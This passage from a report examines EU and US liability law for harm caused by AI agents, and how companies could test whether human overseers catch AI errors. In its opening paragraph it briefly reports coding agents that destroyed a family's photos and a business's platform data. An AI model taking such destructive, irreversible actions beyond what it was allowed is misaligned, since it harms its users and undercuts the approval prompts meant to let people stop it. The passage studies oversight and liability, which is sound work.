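The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property or data. Nick Davidov feared that an agent had permanently destroyed his family's photographs, and a European family that suffered such a loss could have a claim. The directive doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so it probably wouldn't apply to Alexey Grigorev's course platform or to most of the damage that coding agents do to businesses.

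It also doesn't cover an employer whose only failing was overworking its reviewers. Victims have to sue that employer under national law and usually have to prove fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make this easier. According to its text, reproduced by EU Monitor, the opacity and autonomy of some AI systems could make fault "excessively difficult, if not impossible" to prove. The Commission announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

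The withdrawal probably matters less for cases about human oversight than it appears. The proposal's recitals excluded harm caused by a person who considered an AI's advice and then acted on it, so the proposal would have offered little help to a patient whose doctor followed a bad recommendation.

National parliaments must turn the Product Liability Directive into law by 9 December 2026, and several are behind. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that Croatia had passed its law by late November, while Austria and Bulgaria had only drafts that had not reached parliament. In an August update, LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) listed eight countries with published bills, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. The German parliament held the first reading of its bill in March, according to A&O Shearman's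 *Germany* (2026).

If a country misses the deadline, people there generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. The new laws may also vary by country. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that national drafts already differed on the defence for undiscoverable defects, compensation for non-material harm and how much evidence companies must disclose.

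### American law on carelessness, design and warnings

Liability rules vary between US states, but someone who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused harm. Judges and lawyers sometimes use the Hand formula to decide what was reasonable.

A company may argue that the user's mistake, rather than its product, caused the harm. This argument usually fails if the mistake was a foreseeable result of the company's own carelessness. Evidence that most people miss a certain kind of error can therefore help a victim even if the user was careless too.

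Product-liability law also allows claims about a defective design or an inadequate warning. In many states, a person claiming a design defect must show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk. Courts in other states also consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A failure-to-warn claim concerns whether better instructions or warnings would have reduced the risk.

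For an AI agent, an automated check or a recoverable trash folder might count as a reasonable alternative design. The claimant would have to show that the alternative was feasible when the company supplied the product and would probably have prevented the loss. The claimant might instead bring a failure-to-warn claim, arguing that the company should have explained in the prompt that the command would erase live data.

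A warning does not replace a safer design that the manufacturer could reasonably have used. The Supreme Court of Texas applied this principle in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez had tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, despite a prominent label warning that this could cause an explosion. The tyre exploded and injured him. The court upheld an award of damages because there was evidence that a safer tyre design was available.

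An approval prompt is more than a warning because it also lets the user stop the action, but it protects people only if they can recognise the danger. If nearly everyone approves the dangerous command, an AI company has a weak argument that the prompt made its product safe.

Two obstacles could prevent such a claim from succeeding. First, American courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product". In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. Second, people generally can't use product-liability law to recover purely financial losses. A business that loses its database may have to rely on its contract, which the AI company probably wrote.

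States also differ in how they treat an injured person who was partly at fault. Suppose a person overseeing a product loses $100,000 in an accident, and a jury assigns 40% of the fault to the product's maker and 60% to the overseer. The table shows what the maker would owe. The American rows are for a negligence claim, and the European row applies if the product was defective and the directive covers that kind of damage.

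| Rule | If the overseer suffered the loss | If somebody else suffered the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault, as in California and New York | $40,000 | $40,000 to $100,000, depending on the state and the kind of loss |
| Modified comparative fault, as in most states | Nothing | $40,000 to $100,000, depending on the state and the kind of loss |
| Contributory negligence, as in a few states | Nothing | $100,000 |
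| EU Product Liability Directive | A reduced amount or nothing | $100,000 |

If the overseer had 40% of the fault, she would recover $60,000 under either kind of comparative fault but still nothing under contributory negligence. A jury's exact percentages can therefore matter a great deal, although the mock jurors in Nguyen's experiment did not choose them very consistently. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the victims were bystanders, and Tesla had to pay only its third of their compensatory damages. Under the European directive, the driver's share of the fault would not have reduced what a liable manufacturer owed them.

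### Getting the evidence into court

Human-factors experts can tell a jury how long people take to react, what they tend to notice and whether a warning is likely to work. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who studies how people work with automation, testified for the plaintiffs in *Benavides*.

In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs this testimony. The side that calls an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

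- the expert's knowledge will help the jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- the expert used reliable methods
- the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether others have tested and reviewed a method, how often it produces errors and whether experts in the field generally accept it. Some state courts rely mainly on general acceptance.

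An expert could use Anthropic's planted-command test to argue that people often miss dangerous commands in approval prompts. The other side would reply that the testers had nothing to lose and that the prompt or command in the case was different. A judge might let the jury weigh those objections, or might exclude the testimony if the test differed too much from the case. The test would be much weaker evidence of whether a particular user had been careful.

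Judges sometimes exclude human-factors testimony because they think jurors already understand inattention. But jurors may not know that people can look straight at a hazard and still fail to act, as some drivers did on Trent Victor's test track, and hindsight may also mislead them. An expert who has measured what people notice can give jurors information they wouldn't get from common sense.

Company data can be even more useful, because approval rates, complaints and internal tests could show that the company knew about a problem. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant records from the other, within reasonable limits, and a company's own statements are generally admissible against it. A claimant who uses other accidents to prove a defect usually has to show that they happened in substantially similar circumstances. Courts tend to be less strict when the accidents are only meant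 to show that the company had been warned.

Rule 407 generally bars claimants from using a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, so that companies aren't afraid to make improvements. If Anthropic were sued over an accident from before it made auto mode the default, the claimant could not use that change to prove a defect. The claimant might be able to use it to show that an automated check was feasible, if Anthropic disputed that. Many courts distinguish between the improvement and the tests behind it, so the test results might be admissible even when the change isn't.

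### How could a company prove that oversight works?

A company could defend itself better if it had shown in advance that its overseers catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check this under the AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist, or researchers could test whether overseers notice and correct the system's mistakes.

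A checklist might cover whether overseers have been trained, know about automation bias and have a stop button. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) proposes similar questions for hiring software, such as what level of AI literacy overseers need. The answers can reveal an obvious omission, but they don't show that oversight works. Uber's operator in Tempe had training, a steering wheel and a brake pedal, but didn't intervene in time.

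Testing provides better evidence but costs more. It requires people who know how to run such studies, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. The company may have to repeat the test when the AI or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test if the results are unclear. It would be safer to decide whether to test based on how much harm a missed error could do, because a company can clearly pass a checklist while its overseers miss almost every error.

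A company can test whether an overseer misses fewer than 5% of errors by planting errors in her normal work and counting how many she catches. If her true miss rate were exactly 5%, her chance of catching *n* planted errors in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 errors and 4.8% for 59. If she catches all 59, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that her miss rate is below 5%.

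The number of planted errors rises quickly if the company wants to prove a lower miss rate or allow for a mistake.

| Miss rate to rule out | Errors needed if she catches all of them | Errors needed if she misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 22 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

A company has to decide before the test begins how many errors to include and how many misses to allow. If it starts with 59 errors and adds more whenever an overseer misses one, a poor overseer gets extra chances to pass.

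Good overseers can also fail the test. Someone who misses only 2% of errors has about a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row, so she would fail about 70% of the time. A longer test that allowed a few misses would be fairer to her.

The time needed for the test depends mostly on how often errors appear. If half of the cases contained a planted error, a reviewer who spent eight seconds on each case could review 118 cases, 59 of them with errors, in about 16 minutes. But Jeremy Wolfe's visual-search experiments showed that people find a larger share of targets when targets are common, so this test would probably overstate how well she catches errors. If only one case in 1,000 contained an error, she would have to review 59,000 cases to see the same number of errors, which would take about 131 hours.

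A company could split that work among many people, but the result would then measure the group rather than each person. Twenty reviewers with three planted errors each would provide 60 results, but a very careless reviewer might still happen to catch all three. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent and resemble the ones the AI makes. Catching 59 obvious errors would be little evidence that a reviewer would catch a subtle one, and 59 versions of the same error would be closer to one test than to 59. The company also has to count the correct outputs that reviewers reject.

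The AI Act doesn't specify an acceptable miss rate, and a single rate would make little sense for both exam grading and cancer screening. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, companies can't know whether they comply, and almost any arrangement might be called compliant. Rather than set one rate for all, a regulator could require each provider to set a target in advance, justify it by the harm at stake and publish the results.

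A good result would help the provider in court, but it could hurt an overseer who later missed an error, because a mistake that few people make is stronger evidence of carelessness.
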